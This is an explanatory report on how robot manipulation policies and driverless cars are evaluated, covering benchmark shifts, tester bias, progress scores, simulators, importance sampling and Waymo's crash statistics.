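The policies use live images, but not always in a way that helps. With an obstacle in the way, Cosmos Policy succeeded in 9% of rollouts with live images and 50% with frozen ones, and π0.5 in 21% and 41%. Seeing an unfamiliar object may have disrupted a movement that would have avoided it. But in one test that required the arm to recover from a disturbance, π0.5 succeeded in 65% of rollouts with live images and only 19% with frozen ones.

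Taking new images more often did not solve the problem either. Across five policies and five kinds of disturbance, the success rate was 21.6% when the arm finished each chunk of movements before taking new images, 24.1% when it stopped halfway, and 19.2% when it stopped after an eighth. An arm that keeps moving toward a cup's old position may be slow to detect the change, but it may also detect the change and fail to respond correctly.

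Zhou and colleagues concluded in 2025 that policies memorise action sequences and layouts. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* describes similar behaviour: policies kept grasping after the target was gone, made nearly the same movements when the instruction was meaningless, and reached for an object's usual position after it had moved. The paper does not call this memorisation, because a few examples do not establish the mechanism. A policy that ignores the instruction might have learned a shortcut rather than a stored path, because the scene alone identified the task throughout its training.

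The success rates are also evidence against pure replay. When the target started in a new position, π0.5 succeeded in about 73% of rollouts, and it reached half of the targets that moved during the task. Some policies fit the memorisation account much better. OpenVLA-OFT, for example, reached only one moved target in 20. Nearly all the policies scored above 80% with reworded instructions, but this doesn't settle whether they rely on memorisation, because new wording wouldn't affect a policy that ignores its instructions.

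### How the tester affects the result

In tests of real robot arms, a person has to arrange the objects, which a simulator does automatically. Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *RoboChallenge*, describe a service that lets researchers control real arms over the internet and test them on 30 tabletop tasks. In their experience, the measured success rate can swing from 0% to 100% between tests with the same objects, task and policy.

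Three kinds of tester tested the policies on two of the tasks. Experienced testers, who had recorded the demonstrations, tried to reproduce the same range of starting scenes. Uninformed testers had only read the task description. The remaining testers had developed the policies and wanted a good result.

The developers obtained higher success rates than uninformed testers. In one task, the developers learned which positions and angles of a box suited the policy and kept using them, though their placements still looked random. Yakefu and colleagues call this the "sweet spot" effect. Uninformed testers sometimes hit the sweet spot by accident and sometimes chose placements where the policy failed, so their results were less stable.

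A tester's choice of box positions can greatly bias the measured success rate. Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time when the box is on one half of the table and 30% when it is on the other. A tester who uses both halves equally will measure 60%, while one who puts the box on the better half 80% of the time will measure 78%.

To make starting scenes consistent, *RoboChallenge* lays a reference picture over the live camera view, and the tester moves the objects until the two match. Yakefu and colleagues found the results more stable than those of experienced testers. However, the test is narrower because the reference pictures come from the same recording sessions as the training data, though not from the recordings used for training. Each task gets ten rollouts from these familiar scenes, and a developer could tune a policy to them, although the organisers had seen no sign of this. The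 organisers also cannot check what is controlling the arm, because the policy runs on the user's own computer. In principle, a person could be steering it.

In the first results, from October 2025, the best entry was π0.5 trained separately for each task, which succeeded in about 43% of rollouts. It completed three tasks every time, including stacking bowls, and never completed seven others. A version trained on several tasks together, with about 50 demonstrations of each, succeeded in 18%. Across all five entries, the average success rate was 42% for simple picking and placing, 8% for tasks with soft materials such as cloth, and 5%, the lowest, for tasks in which the same view can occur at different stages. For example, a policy that receives only the current image cannot determine whether it has already pressed the first of three buttons.

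### What a progress score adds

Because many of these tasks ended in failure, Yakefu and colleagues also award points for partial progress. In the drawer-opening task, the robot earns 2 points for reaching the drawer, 3 for turning the gripper towards the handle, 4 for pulling the drawer open and 1 for moving the arm back. They deduct half a point for each retry. The maximum score over ten rollouts is 100.

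These scores show differences that a success rate doesn't. Neither π0.5 nor CogACT, another VLA, ever finished sorting books, but π0.5 earned 60 points and CogACT earned 9.5. A developer can see from this that π0.5 is much closer to working. But such scores would mislead a customer. A policy called π0 earned 50 points on a drawer-opening task without ever opening the drawer. It could have earned them by reaching the handle and turning the gripper on every attempt.

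The points also depend on what whoever set them thought mattered. Under the rule for retries, a robot that drops a plastic cup and picks it up again loses 5% of the marks for that rollout. The same rule would be far too lenient for a full glass of hot tea. Progress scores are therefore more useful for choosing what to improve than for supporting a safety claim.

### Why backgrounds matter less than cameras

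Yakefu and colleagues say that VLAs tolerate changed backgrounds and partly hidden objects, which seems to conflict with the collapse on LIBERO, but their evidence is thin. They altered the images in one input from a typical run and found that the predicted movements stayed largely the same. This is an open-loop test of a single situation, so it cannot show whether small differences would have grown as the arm moved.

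However, the simulated results agree with them about backgrounds. The table above shows that new colours, lighting and table textures lower most of the listed policies' scores by only a few points. Neither these changes nor moving the camera alters the correct movement, but moving the camera shifts every object in the image. A policy that has learned to link a place in the image to a place on the table will then reach for the wrong spot.

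The claim about hidden objects is harder to accept. When an object blocked the main camera's view of the target throughout the task, π0.5's success rate fell from 93.3% to about 77%. A second view from a wrist camera clearly helped OpenVLA-OFT. The version without one fell from 89.2% to under 2%, while the version with one still succeeded about 66% of the time.

The training data probably explain much of the sensitivity to cameras. Policies for LIBERO learn from scenes with fixed viewpoints. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) tested policies trained on DROID, a large collection of recordings from many real places, and listed coping with varied viewpoints among the policies' main strengths. Nobody has tested both groups with the same camera movements, so the comparison is only suggestive. A laboratory can't assume that a slowly drifting camera is harmless, and *RoboChallenge*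 deliberately leaves such drift in its tests.

### What large-scale pretraining improves

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) reports one of the most careful comparisons on real arms. The team, from the Toyota Research Institute (TRI), studied large behaviour models, which are policies trained on demonstrations of many tasks. It pretrained a model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, roughly a third of them its own. It then fine-tuned copies of the model by training each one further on a single task, and compared each copy with a policy trained only on that task.

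The comparison used two-armed robots and included 1,800 real rollouts and more than 47,000 simulated ones, with 50 real rollouts for each combination of task, policy and condition. The testers did not know which policy was running. They used an image overlay to arrange each starting scene, then ran every policy from it in random order before moving to the next, so any change in light during the afternoon affected all the policies about equally. Other staff rechecked about a quarter of the real rollouts and disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.3% of them.

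When results from all tasks were combined, the fine-tuned model outperformed the single-task policies in familiar conditions, and its advantage grew under distribution shift. In simulation, it was statistically better on 3 of 16 familiar tasks under normal conditions and on 10 of 16 with changed lighting, textures and camera settings. It also needed only a third to a fifth as much task-specific data to reach the same performance. In setting a breakfast table, a model fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations outperformed a single-task policy trained on all of them.

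Pretraining without fine-tuning was much less useful. In eight comparisons on real arms, the pretrained model was statistically indistinguishable from the single-task policy in five and worse in three. The team suspects that its small language component made the model hard to direct with instructions. Even after fine-tuning, the model succeeded in only 33.5% of rollouts in a simulated task of turning a cup upside down, because in 89 of 200 the arm never left its starting position. The arm in Cowling's experiment also stayed motionless, and cutting pauses from the recordings fixed the problem. Here, cutting pauses helped the single-task policies but made the pretrained model more likely to start a task nobody had asked for.

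The absolute success rates provide little evidence about reliability, because the team deliberately made tasks hard enough for policies to succeed about half the time. That level is useful for comparing policies but is unrelated to what a household or factory would accept. With only 50 rollouts per policy, the lack of a significant result on some tasks doesn't show that the policies were equally good. The team also tested only one trained version of each policy, and training the same design again could produce a better or worse one.

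The TRI team warns that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise, because they run too few trials for the small effects they report. After its own tests, the team found that its code had mistakenly scaled some pretraining data with values meant for another source. A smaller rerun in simulation suggested that the error had made little difference in normal conditions and had slightly worsened the pretrained model's performance under distribution shift. The team notes that choices about scaling data often affect performance more than policy design does, which makes it risky to credit a better score to a new design.

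### Rankings from many laboratories

Repeating the same scene for every policy makes comparisons fair but limits the number of places and tasks. Atreya and colleagues instead had evaluators at seven universities, all using the same type of arm, invent their own tasks and scenes. For each task, the evaluators ran two policies one after the other from closely matched starting conditions, without knowing which policies they were. They gave each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, chose the one they preferred and explained why. The project collected 612 comparisons of seven policies.

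The Bradley-Terry model is a standard way to turn such choices into a ranking. It works like the reward model described earlier, except that it gives a strength, θ, to each policy instead of a score to each attempt. Atreya and colleagues added estimates of how hard each comparison's task was, since a task that is trivial for both policies gives little evidence about which is better. To check the ranking, they had evaluators run the other five policies on every task, bringing the total to 4,284 rollouts, and ranked the policies by average progress. The pairwise ranking was closer to this larger one than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. The check is somewhat biased towards their method, because the larger ranking includes the tasks, evaluators and rollouts used for the pairwise one.

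Even a perfect ranking does not measure how often any policy fails. The predicted preferences depend only on the differences between the policies' strengths, so adding the same number to every θ leaves them unchanged. For example, suppose policy A succeeds in 99% of rollouts and policy B in 98%, independently of each other. Both succeed or both fail in 97% of comparisons, and A wins about two-thirds of the rest. The proportions are the same if A succeeds in 2% of rollouts and B in 1%, so an evaluator who recorded only which policy did better could not tell whether both policies were excellent or nearly useless.

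Preferences contain information that progress scores miss, and the two disagreed in 11% of comparisons. In one case, both policies moved a computer mouse to the right place and received the same score, but the evaluator preferred the one that hadn't dropped it on the way. Other evaluators preferred quick, decisive movement, which looks good in a demonstration but could be dangerous near a person. Evaluators never had to report whether a movement was hazardous. New policies first had to pass a trial with someone ready to intervene, but this trial was mainly meant to protect the robots.

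Letting evaluators choose their own tasks revealed failures that a fixed list might have missed. The policies did best at moving single objects and struggled with tools, cloth and precise alignment. Atreya and colleagues used a language model to summarise the evaluators' comments on π0-FAST-DROID, the strongest policy. According to the summary, it moved when instructed to do nothing, and sometimes reached the goal without letting go of the object. A person standing near such an arm would need a stop button that works independently of the policy.

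### Hands, force and dropped objects

All the tests described so far used grippers, even when the researchers called the tasks dexterous. A robot hand with several fingers can also turn an object within its grasp, which is called in-hand manipulation. Testers typically measure how close the object gets to a target orientation and how many turns the hand completes before dropping it. In 2018 OpenAI's Dactyl project counted successful rotations of a block until the hand dropped it, took more than 80 seconds over one rotation, or reached 50. In ten trials with precise tracking of the block, the count ranged from 1 to 50, with a median of 13. A hand that succeeds in 95% of its rotations would have about the same median, so even a 95% success rate can mean failure within a minute or two of continuous work.

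Evidence about robot hands is weaker than evidence about grippers. In the survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, Pei (2026) finds that papers typically report 10 to 20 real trials per condition without confidence intervals. Pei also cites DexVerse, a benchmark of 100 simulated tasks, on which general-purpose policies failed almost every task that required fine contact. On another benchmark, HandsOn, a leading general AI model without task-specific training succeeded in 5.2% of one group of tasks and 1.9% of a harder group. A robot competition in Beijing in August 2026 included more physical tests, such as weighing out 20 grams of powder to within half a gram.

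Success rates usually don't measure force, because the test checks where the object ends up. A hand that cracks a plastic cup can still pass if it puts the cup upright on the shelf. In simulation, the object may not be able to crack at all, and none of the 42 shifts in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* varies weight, friction or stiffness. *RoboChallenge* records camera images and the robot's position but left out force and torque sensors to keep the system simple. A tester watching the video may notice a crushed box but not a grip twice as strong as necessary.

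A robot can also cause damage while completing a task. Pei describes a simulated chemistry benchmark, Labimus, in which arms could finish a weighing procedure without producing a valid measurement. The final scene may look correct even if the robot spilled powder or contaminated a spoon. To catch such errors, a tester has to decide before the test how much damage counts as a failure, and then weigh the powder or inspect the object.

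Drops are easier to see, but a score can leave them out just as easily. The TRI team's testers recorded, for example, whether the robot had dropped the apple, but the team's progress score counted only completed steps. Suppose two robot hands each put away 97 of 100 glasses. The first fails to pick up the other three, and the second drops them on a tiled floor. Both have a success rate of 97%, but only the second leaves broken glass where people walk. Drops also interrupt testing, because someone has to put the object back before the next attempt. A success rate alone leaves out this work, which a household would have to do.

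Pei proposes that every test of a hand should record contact forces, slips, damage to objects and human takeovers alongside successes. Contact force matters for people's safety as well as for fragile objects. In one study Pei cites, the impact threshold at the shoulder was about 272 newtons for a cylinder but only 168 for a wedge, so a limit measured with a blunt part of the arm may be too high for a fingertip or a held tool. Pei found no safety standard for pinching or crushing between a robot's fingers, so for now developers have to choose those limits as well as test them.

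## Can simulation stand in for tests on real machines?

A robot can fail a thousand times in a simulator without damaging anything. Developers use simulation to rank policies, to predict how often a policy will succeed on a real machine, and to search for dangerous failures. A simulator can work well for one of these purposes and poorly for another. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), a paper on simulators learned from video, draws a similar distinction among three things that simulated scores might preserve from reality: the ranking of policies, success prediction and the risk profile.

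These made-up results show how ranking and prediction can come apart.

| Policy | Real success rate | Simulated success rate | Real failures per 100 rollouts | Simulated failures per 100 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 96% | 20 | 4 |
| B | 60% | 87% | 40 | 13 |
| C | 40% | 78% | 60 | 22 |
| D | 20% | 69% | 80 | 31 |

The simulator puts all four policies in the right order. Each 10-point increase in real success rate corresponds to a 4.5-point increase in simulation, so the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, is 1. Researchers also use the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each policy, it takes the largest gap in real success rate to any policy that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, then averages these gaps. Here the MMRV is 0, so both metrics have their best possible values. But policy A fails five times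 as often in reality as in simulation. This doesn't matter to a developer choosing between A and B, but it would invalidate a safety case that relied on the simulated failure rate of 4%.

### Ranking policies in rebuilt scenes

*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes simulated copies of real scenes. A user films the scene for two to five minutes, and a program converts the video into a large set of small coloured discs, a technique called Gaussian splatting. The program can draw these discs from any viewpoint, including a camera on the robot's wrist. It also derives solid surfaces from them so that a physics engine can calculate contacts. A generative model turns photographs of objects into 3D models, and the user arranges these and defines what counts as success. A new scene typically takes less than 20 minutes of human work and less than an hour overall.

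The simulated copies alone did not rank policies accurately. Small visual differences, such as missing shadows between objects, changed how the policies behaved. Jain and colleagues therefore trained each policy briefly on a mixture of its original data and about 350 simulated demonstrations from 15 other scenes. This adapts the policy to the look of the simulator without teaching it the test tasks. It also means the simulator tests an altered version of each policy, while the real robot runs the original. The ranking can still be accurate, but the original may make a dangerous movement that the altered version does not.

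In the later conference version, Jain and colleagues compared five policies in six real scenes and their simulated copies, using 600 real rollouts. The average correlation was 0.83. LIBERO predicted real results much less well, because nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95% on it while their real performance ranged from poor to good. Another test varied the objects' friction and mass by up to 20% and the controller settings by up to 10%. All the policies did worse, but the correlation with reality stayed at 0.76 or above. Errors in the physics therefore seem to affect predicted success rates more than rankings.

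The paper's most impressive figure is a correlation of 0.98 with scores from RoboArena, the ranking based on tests at many universities. It is based on only four policies, because RoboArena had no results for the fifth. With a sample that small, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.33 to almost 1, and a random ordering of the four policies would be correct one time in 24. The paired tests make chance a less likely explanation, though they used the same four policies and one more. The rebuilt scenes also contain only rigid objects, while RoboArena includes cloth and other soft materials.

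A high correlation is also easier to get when the policies' real success rates vary widely. Suppose a simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the real success rates have a standard deviation of 25 points, the expected correlation is about 0.98. If theirs is only 5 points, it falls to about 0.71. Developers often compare successive versions of one policy, which is closer to the second case. Jain and colleagues recommend their method for quick estimates during development and say that it does not entirely replace real tests.

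### RoboDojo's two leaderboards

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 policies on 42 simulated tasks and ten of those policies on 18 real tasks, using three types of two-armed robot. The best policy in simulation succeeded in 8.8% of rollouts, while expert operators controlling the simulated robot succeeded in 76%. On real robots the best policy succeeded in 12.8% and the experts in 100%.

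Chen and colleagues describe the simulation and real-robot rankings as partially aligned but give no correlation. The rank correlation calculated from their published scores is about 0.58 across the ten policies. Much of this correlation comes from two weak policies, Spirit v1.5 and DM0, which took the last two places in both rankings. Without them, it falls to 0.19. InternVLA-A1 rose from eighth in simulation to second on real robots. This jump is unlikely to be due to chance, because the policy's overall score on real robots varied by only about a point when Chen and colleagues repeated the tests.

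The result is weak evidence against the simulator, since the real tasks were deliberately different from the simulated ones. It is better evidence that a policy's rank on a simulated leaderboard is a poor guide to how it will do at other tasks. Rankings can change even within simulation. *XPolicyLab* (2026), a paper from the same project, reports that on RoboTwin, another simulated benchmark, FastWAM led the ten listed policies with 77.8% in standard scenes but came last with 1.9% in randomised ones. π0.5 fell only from 70.7% to 46.0%.

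In the real tests, DM0 moved so erratically that staff had to watch it closely or step in. The simulated scores could not reveal this danger, and in simulation such movements may only lower the score. Real testing was also fairly quick, with 180 rollouts of π0.5 taking 202 minutes, including scene resets.

### Video models as simulators

A developer can train a video model to predict the images the robot's cameras will capture after a given movement, instead of building simulated objects and physics. The policy chooses a movement, the model generates the next images, and the policy responds to them.

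The Gemini Robotics Team (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, adapted Google's Veo 2 video model in this way. The team compared eight versions of a policy on five tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and ran more than 1,600 real trials across the study. The video model ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their success rates. The team also used an image editor to add unfamiliar objects, distractions and backgrounds, then recreated the edited scenes with real objects. For the best policy, the video model correctly predicted that a new object to handle would cause the most trouble and distracting toys the least.

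These simulated rollouts lasted only eight seconds, and people had to judge success by watching the videos. The model also had difficulty simulating contact, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. Its errors were in the opposite direction to those in the made-up table. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found simulated scores slightly above the real ones, so developers can't correct every video model's scores by subtracting the same amount.

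How well simulated tests match real ones varies widely between models. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 with real evaluations. However, Jain and colleagues found that Ctrl-World, an openly available video model, misranked policies because it often generated false events when the robot touched something. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that good agreement depends on which policies the testers chose. A simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a new one that reaches unfamiliar situations or exploits a flaw in the model.

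A video model can predict a policy's success rate correctly and still be wrong about why the policy fails. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared failures in seven video models with failures in conventional simulators and on a humanoid robot. In one example, a policy picked up a cloth and dropped it, but in the generated video it tried to pick up the basket instead. A developer who trusted the video would work on the policy's choice of object when the problem was its grip. On the RoboTwin tasks, the models' predicted frequencies of planning and execution failures were wrong by 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points on average. The models are also poorly suited to finding where a policy stops working, because when a small change in the scene sharply altered a policy's success rate, 95.2% of their responses understated the change.

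Some models also tend to predict success when the real outcome is failure. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) examined 231 failures with Cosmos Policy, which predicts both a video of an attempt and a value for how well it will turn out. The value was wrongly optimistic in 71.4% of cases and the video in 58.0%. A repaired version lowered these rates to 28.1% for the value and 45.0% for the video.

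### Predicting a real success rate

A biased simulator can help to estimate a real success rate if there are some real tests to correct it. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) does this with a statistical method called prediction-powered inference. The tester runs many scenes in simulation, and runs a random selection of scenes both in simulation and on the real robot. The estimate is the simulated success rate plus the average difference (real minus simulated) between the results in the paired scenes.

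Suppose a policy succeeds in 85% of 1,000 simulated scenes. In another 100 scenes, it succeeds 86 times in simulation and 70 times in reality. The correction is −16 points, so the estimated real success rate is 69%.

The gain in precision depends on how often the simulator correctly predicts the real result in individual scenes. If the simulated and real results differ in 20 of the 100 paired scenes, the 95% margin of error is about 8.5 points, compared with 9 points from the real trials alone, so the 1,000 simulated runs add almost nothing. If the results differ in only five scenes, each a success in simulation and a failure in the real trial, the margin falls to about 5 points, which would otherwise take roughly 300 real trials. A high correlation across policies does not show which case applies. More simulated runs would not help much, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from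 the paired scenes.

### Searching for rare failures

Dangerous failures are hard to measure in simulation because almost every run is uneventful. With importance sampling, the tester runs dangerous conditions more often than they really occur and then corrects for the difference. The tester estimates each condition's real share p and chooses its share q of the test runs, making q larger than p for the dangerous conditions. Each failure is weighted by p/q, and the estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs.

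Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van in one of every 10,000 encounters between a driverless car and a pedestrian, and the car fails to stop in time in 5% of those cases. A tester who simulates 10,000 encounters in their natural proportions can expect one such child and will probably see no collision. If the tester makes the child run out in half of the encounters instead, the same number of runs can be expected to produce about 250 collisions.

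| | Ordinary encounter | Child runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Share in real traffic, p | 99.99% | 0.01% |
| Share in the test, q | 50% | 50% |
| Weight, p/q | 1.9998 | 0.0002 |
| Simulated encounters | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Collisions | 0 | 250 |
| Weighted collisions | 0 | 0.05 |

The estimate is five collisions per million encounters, with a margin of error of about 12%. Ordinary sampling would need around 50 million encounters to be as precise.

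This precision depends on the tester's assumptions. If children actually run out five times as often as assumed, the true rate from this danger is five times higher, and running more simulations will not reveal the mistake. The zero in the ordinary column is also weak evidence of a low rate, because by the 3/n rule, 5,000 encounters without a collision are compatible with a rate of up to 600 per million, which is 120 times the estimate. The test measures the danger the tester had in mind but provides very little information about others.

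A tester who doesn't know which conditions are dangerous can have a program look for them. Ritchie Lee and colleagues introduced one such method, adaptive stress testing, in 2015 for a system that prevents aircraft collisions, and Mark Koren and colleagues applied it to cars in 2018. A learning program controls the surroundings, for example by choosing how a pedestrian walks and how much noise affects the car's sensors. It earns a reward for causing a collision and loses points for unlikely events, so it looks for the most likely way a crash could happen. This gives engineers an example of a crash to study but doesn't measure how often crashes would happen.

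In 2023, Shuo Feng and colleagues combined this kind of search with importance sampling in a study in Nature. They trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres when these were most informative. Learning is normally slow because nearly all driving is uneventful, so they trained only on the safety-critical steps, an approach they called dense learning. They then tested a real car on closed tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic, and weighted the results to estimate a crash rate. They reported that this was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic. The estimate still depends on their model of how often human drivers make each manoeuvre.

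Generative models have since made it possible to search for dangers that are hard to build in a conventional simulator. The Gemini Robotics Team edited hazards into pictures of a robot's workspace and let the policy act in the resulting video. In the video, the robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it followed an instruction to close a laptop that had scissors lying on it. The team reproduced both failures on a real robot with props. This is good evidence that video models can be used to find real dangers without putting anyone at risk. But the team did not measure how many dangers the model missed, so a search that finds nothing would not show that the policy is safe.

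### Driving through recorded streets

Developers of driving software often test a new version in a simulated scene rebuilt from a log, a recording of what a car's sensors detected on a real journey. If the car slows down, traffic that only replays the log can run into it, so the simulated road users have to react to the car.

How the simulated drivers around the test car react can decide the result. Suppose the test car brakes hard while another car follows 20 metres behind, both travelling at 15 metres a second. If both cars brake equally hard, the gap shrinks by 15 metres for every second the following driver takes to react. With a reaction time of 1 second the cars stop 5 metres apart, and with 1.5 seconds they collide. A simulator will therefore understate the danger of abrupt braking if its drivers are too alert and overstate it if they are too distracted. Developers either write rules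 for the simulated drivers or train them on recorded traffic, which contains few examples of people reacting to an imminent crash.

Developers can also recreate real crashes in simulation. In 2021, Waymo published simulations of 72 fatal crashes around Chandler, Arizona. Its simulated car avoided all 52 crashes in which it replaced the road user who started the conflict, and 82% of those in which it replaced the one who had to respond. These results are encouraging, but they come from the company's own simulator, and crashes between human drivers cannot include the mistakes that only a driverless car would make.

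### How do developers check a simulator?

Engineers usually check the parts of a simulator before the whole. They can compare simulated and real braking distances on a test track, run the same pedestrian detector on real and simulated images of one scene, and compare the speeds and gaps in simulated traffic with recorded ones. For complete behaviour, *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Yang, Eppner and colleagues, 2025) proposes three measures for robot arms that would also suit cars. The first two are the difference between success rates in matched scenes and how far the simulated and real movements diverge. The third is the probability that the real success rate exceeds a required level, given the simulated one. The third matters most for a safety case, but Yang and colleagues left measuring it to future experiments.

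Checking a simulator against real tests supports its use only in the conditions tested. Fifty stops on dry asphalt give no reason to trust the simulator on ice, and a simulator that is accurate for one version of the software may be less accurate for the next if that version drives closer to other cars. Rare outcomes are the hardest to check. Comparing a predicted death rate with the real one would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, which the simulation was meant to avoid. Developers have to check more frequent events instead, such as hard braking and minor collisions, and argue that the simulator is equally reliable for deaths.

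### Failures that nobody modelled

In August 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise drove into wet concrete at a San Francisco roadworks site and got stuck. A simulator in which every road surface is solid will never produce this failure, however many miles the car drives in it. Importance sampling cannot help, because it can only make an event more frequent if the simulator can already produce it. Adaptive stress testing can find surprising combinations of the conditions in the simulator, but someone still has to put those conditions there. This dependence on what people include is the main limit on simulation as evidence of safety, and faster computers do not remove it.

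Developers with large fleets reply that their logs contain events their engineers failed to imagine. The argument is strong for events that are rare but not extremely rare. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour will encounter a once-in-10-million-miles event about twice a year, and a fleet of 2,500 will encounter it about 55 times. After the first encounter, engineers can rebuild the scene in simulation, vary the speed, weather and positions, and test every later version of the software on thousands of variants.

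The logs can also be used to estimate roughly how much is still missing. If a company has sorted 1,000 incidents into kinds, and 60 of them are the only example of their kind, the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about 6%, according to a standard statistical method called the Good-Turing estimate. The estimate holds only while the cars keep driving in similar places, so it may be far too low after a move to a snowy city.

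Fleet logs have other limits. A car that fails to detect a cyclist may record nothing unusual, so nobody reviews the near miss. New software can introduce failures that no earlier log contains. Each kind of failure also has to happen on a public road before the logs can include it, which puts people nearby at risk. Makers of household robots can collect fewer logs than car companies because they have fewer machines in use and many customers will not want to share recordings from inside their homes.

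## Are driverless cars safer than human drivers?

Cars operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on comparable streets, and they have driven enough on public roads to support that comparison. Most other companies don't publish how far their cars drive, so outsiders can't make the same comparison for them.

### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the human baseline of 3.77. That is about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off were also 82% less frequent than for human drivers, and crashes with a serious injury or death were down 95%.

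The reduction in injury crashes depends heavily on the type of crash:

| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary, following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
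| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those in the human baseline. In most of Waymo's, the other driver probably ran into the Waymo. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined 15 front-to-rear crashes between a driverless Waymo and one other vehicle in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The Waymo was in front in 13. Per mile, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into them only 40% less often, a difference that could be due to chance.

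Abrupt braking by the driverless cars may cause some of these crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared driverless cars from all companies with human-driven ones. The driverless cars were standing still in 52% of their rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars, so a larger share were moving when the crash happened. However, the IIHS figures suggest that other drivers hit Waymo's cars less often than they hit human-driven ones, which would be unlikely if abrupt braking were a major problem.

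### How the comparison is built

Waymo takes its crash data from reports that companies must file with NHTSA. It counts a crash if another vehicle, person or object touched one of its cars in traffic, regardless of who was at fault. It counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars. The figures for human drivers come from police records of crashes involving passenger vehicles in the same counties.

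The human rate counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi company's records are like those of one of these drivers, so comparing them with human crashes per mile would make the robotaxis look about twice as bad as they are. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles.

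Waymo then corrects for injury crashes that people never report to the police. NHTSA estimates that these are 32% of the total, so Waymo divides the number in police records by 0.68. Without this correction, the human baseline falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage falls from 82% to 74%. For front-to-rear crashes, the advantage falls from 48% to about 23%, assuming that people fail to report these crashes as often as others. The airbag and serious-injury comparisons, including the 82% reduction in airbag crashes, don't use this correction.

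Waymo also adjusts the human baseline for where its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have two crashes per million miles in the suburbs and six in the city centre, and do three-quarters of their driving in the suburbs. Their average is three. If a robotaxi fleet drives equally in both places, the fair baseline is four. On data through July 2024, Waymo's actual adjustment raised the human injury-crash rate from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles, or by 29% (Waymo, 2025). Waymo doesn't adjust for the time of day, because the public mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if robotaxis do more of their driving then, the baseline is too low and understates their advantage.

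The baseline leaves out freeways, and Waymo has driven too little on them for a separate comparison. Its results therefore don't measure how safe its cars are at freeway speeds. They also provide little evidence about driving in snow, because none of the cities gets much of it.

### Serious injuries and deaths

The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on very few crashes. Waymo reports a reduction of 94.82%, or 55 fewer crashes, which implies that its cars had three where human drivers would have had 58. The figures for individual cities imply that one was in Phoenix and two were in San Francisco.

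Waymo's cars had three serious crashes, compared with the 58 expected at the human rate. By the exact method for rare events, a count of three is compatible with a long-run average of between 0.62 and 8.77. That is a reduction of between 85% and 99%, if the expected number is correct. Waymo's serious-crash rate is therefore very likely far below the human one, but three crashes are too few to distinguish a reduction of 88% from one of 98%.

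The figures for single cities need more caution. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes for both Atlanta and Los Angeles. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the same distance, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had zero about 15% of the time. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten, so zero crashes is very unlikely to be luck.

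With so few events, how Waymo classifies each one also matters. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report records a serious injury or a death, and marks it "unknown" if the company cannot get the report in time. In June 2026 an SUV hit a stopped Waymo from behind in Scottsdale, near Phoenix. According to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, which reproduces the federal report, the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. But Waymo's figures for December 2025 already implied three serious crashes, so the company has probably not added this one. Adding it would change the reduction only from 95% to 93%.

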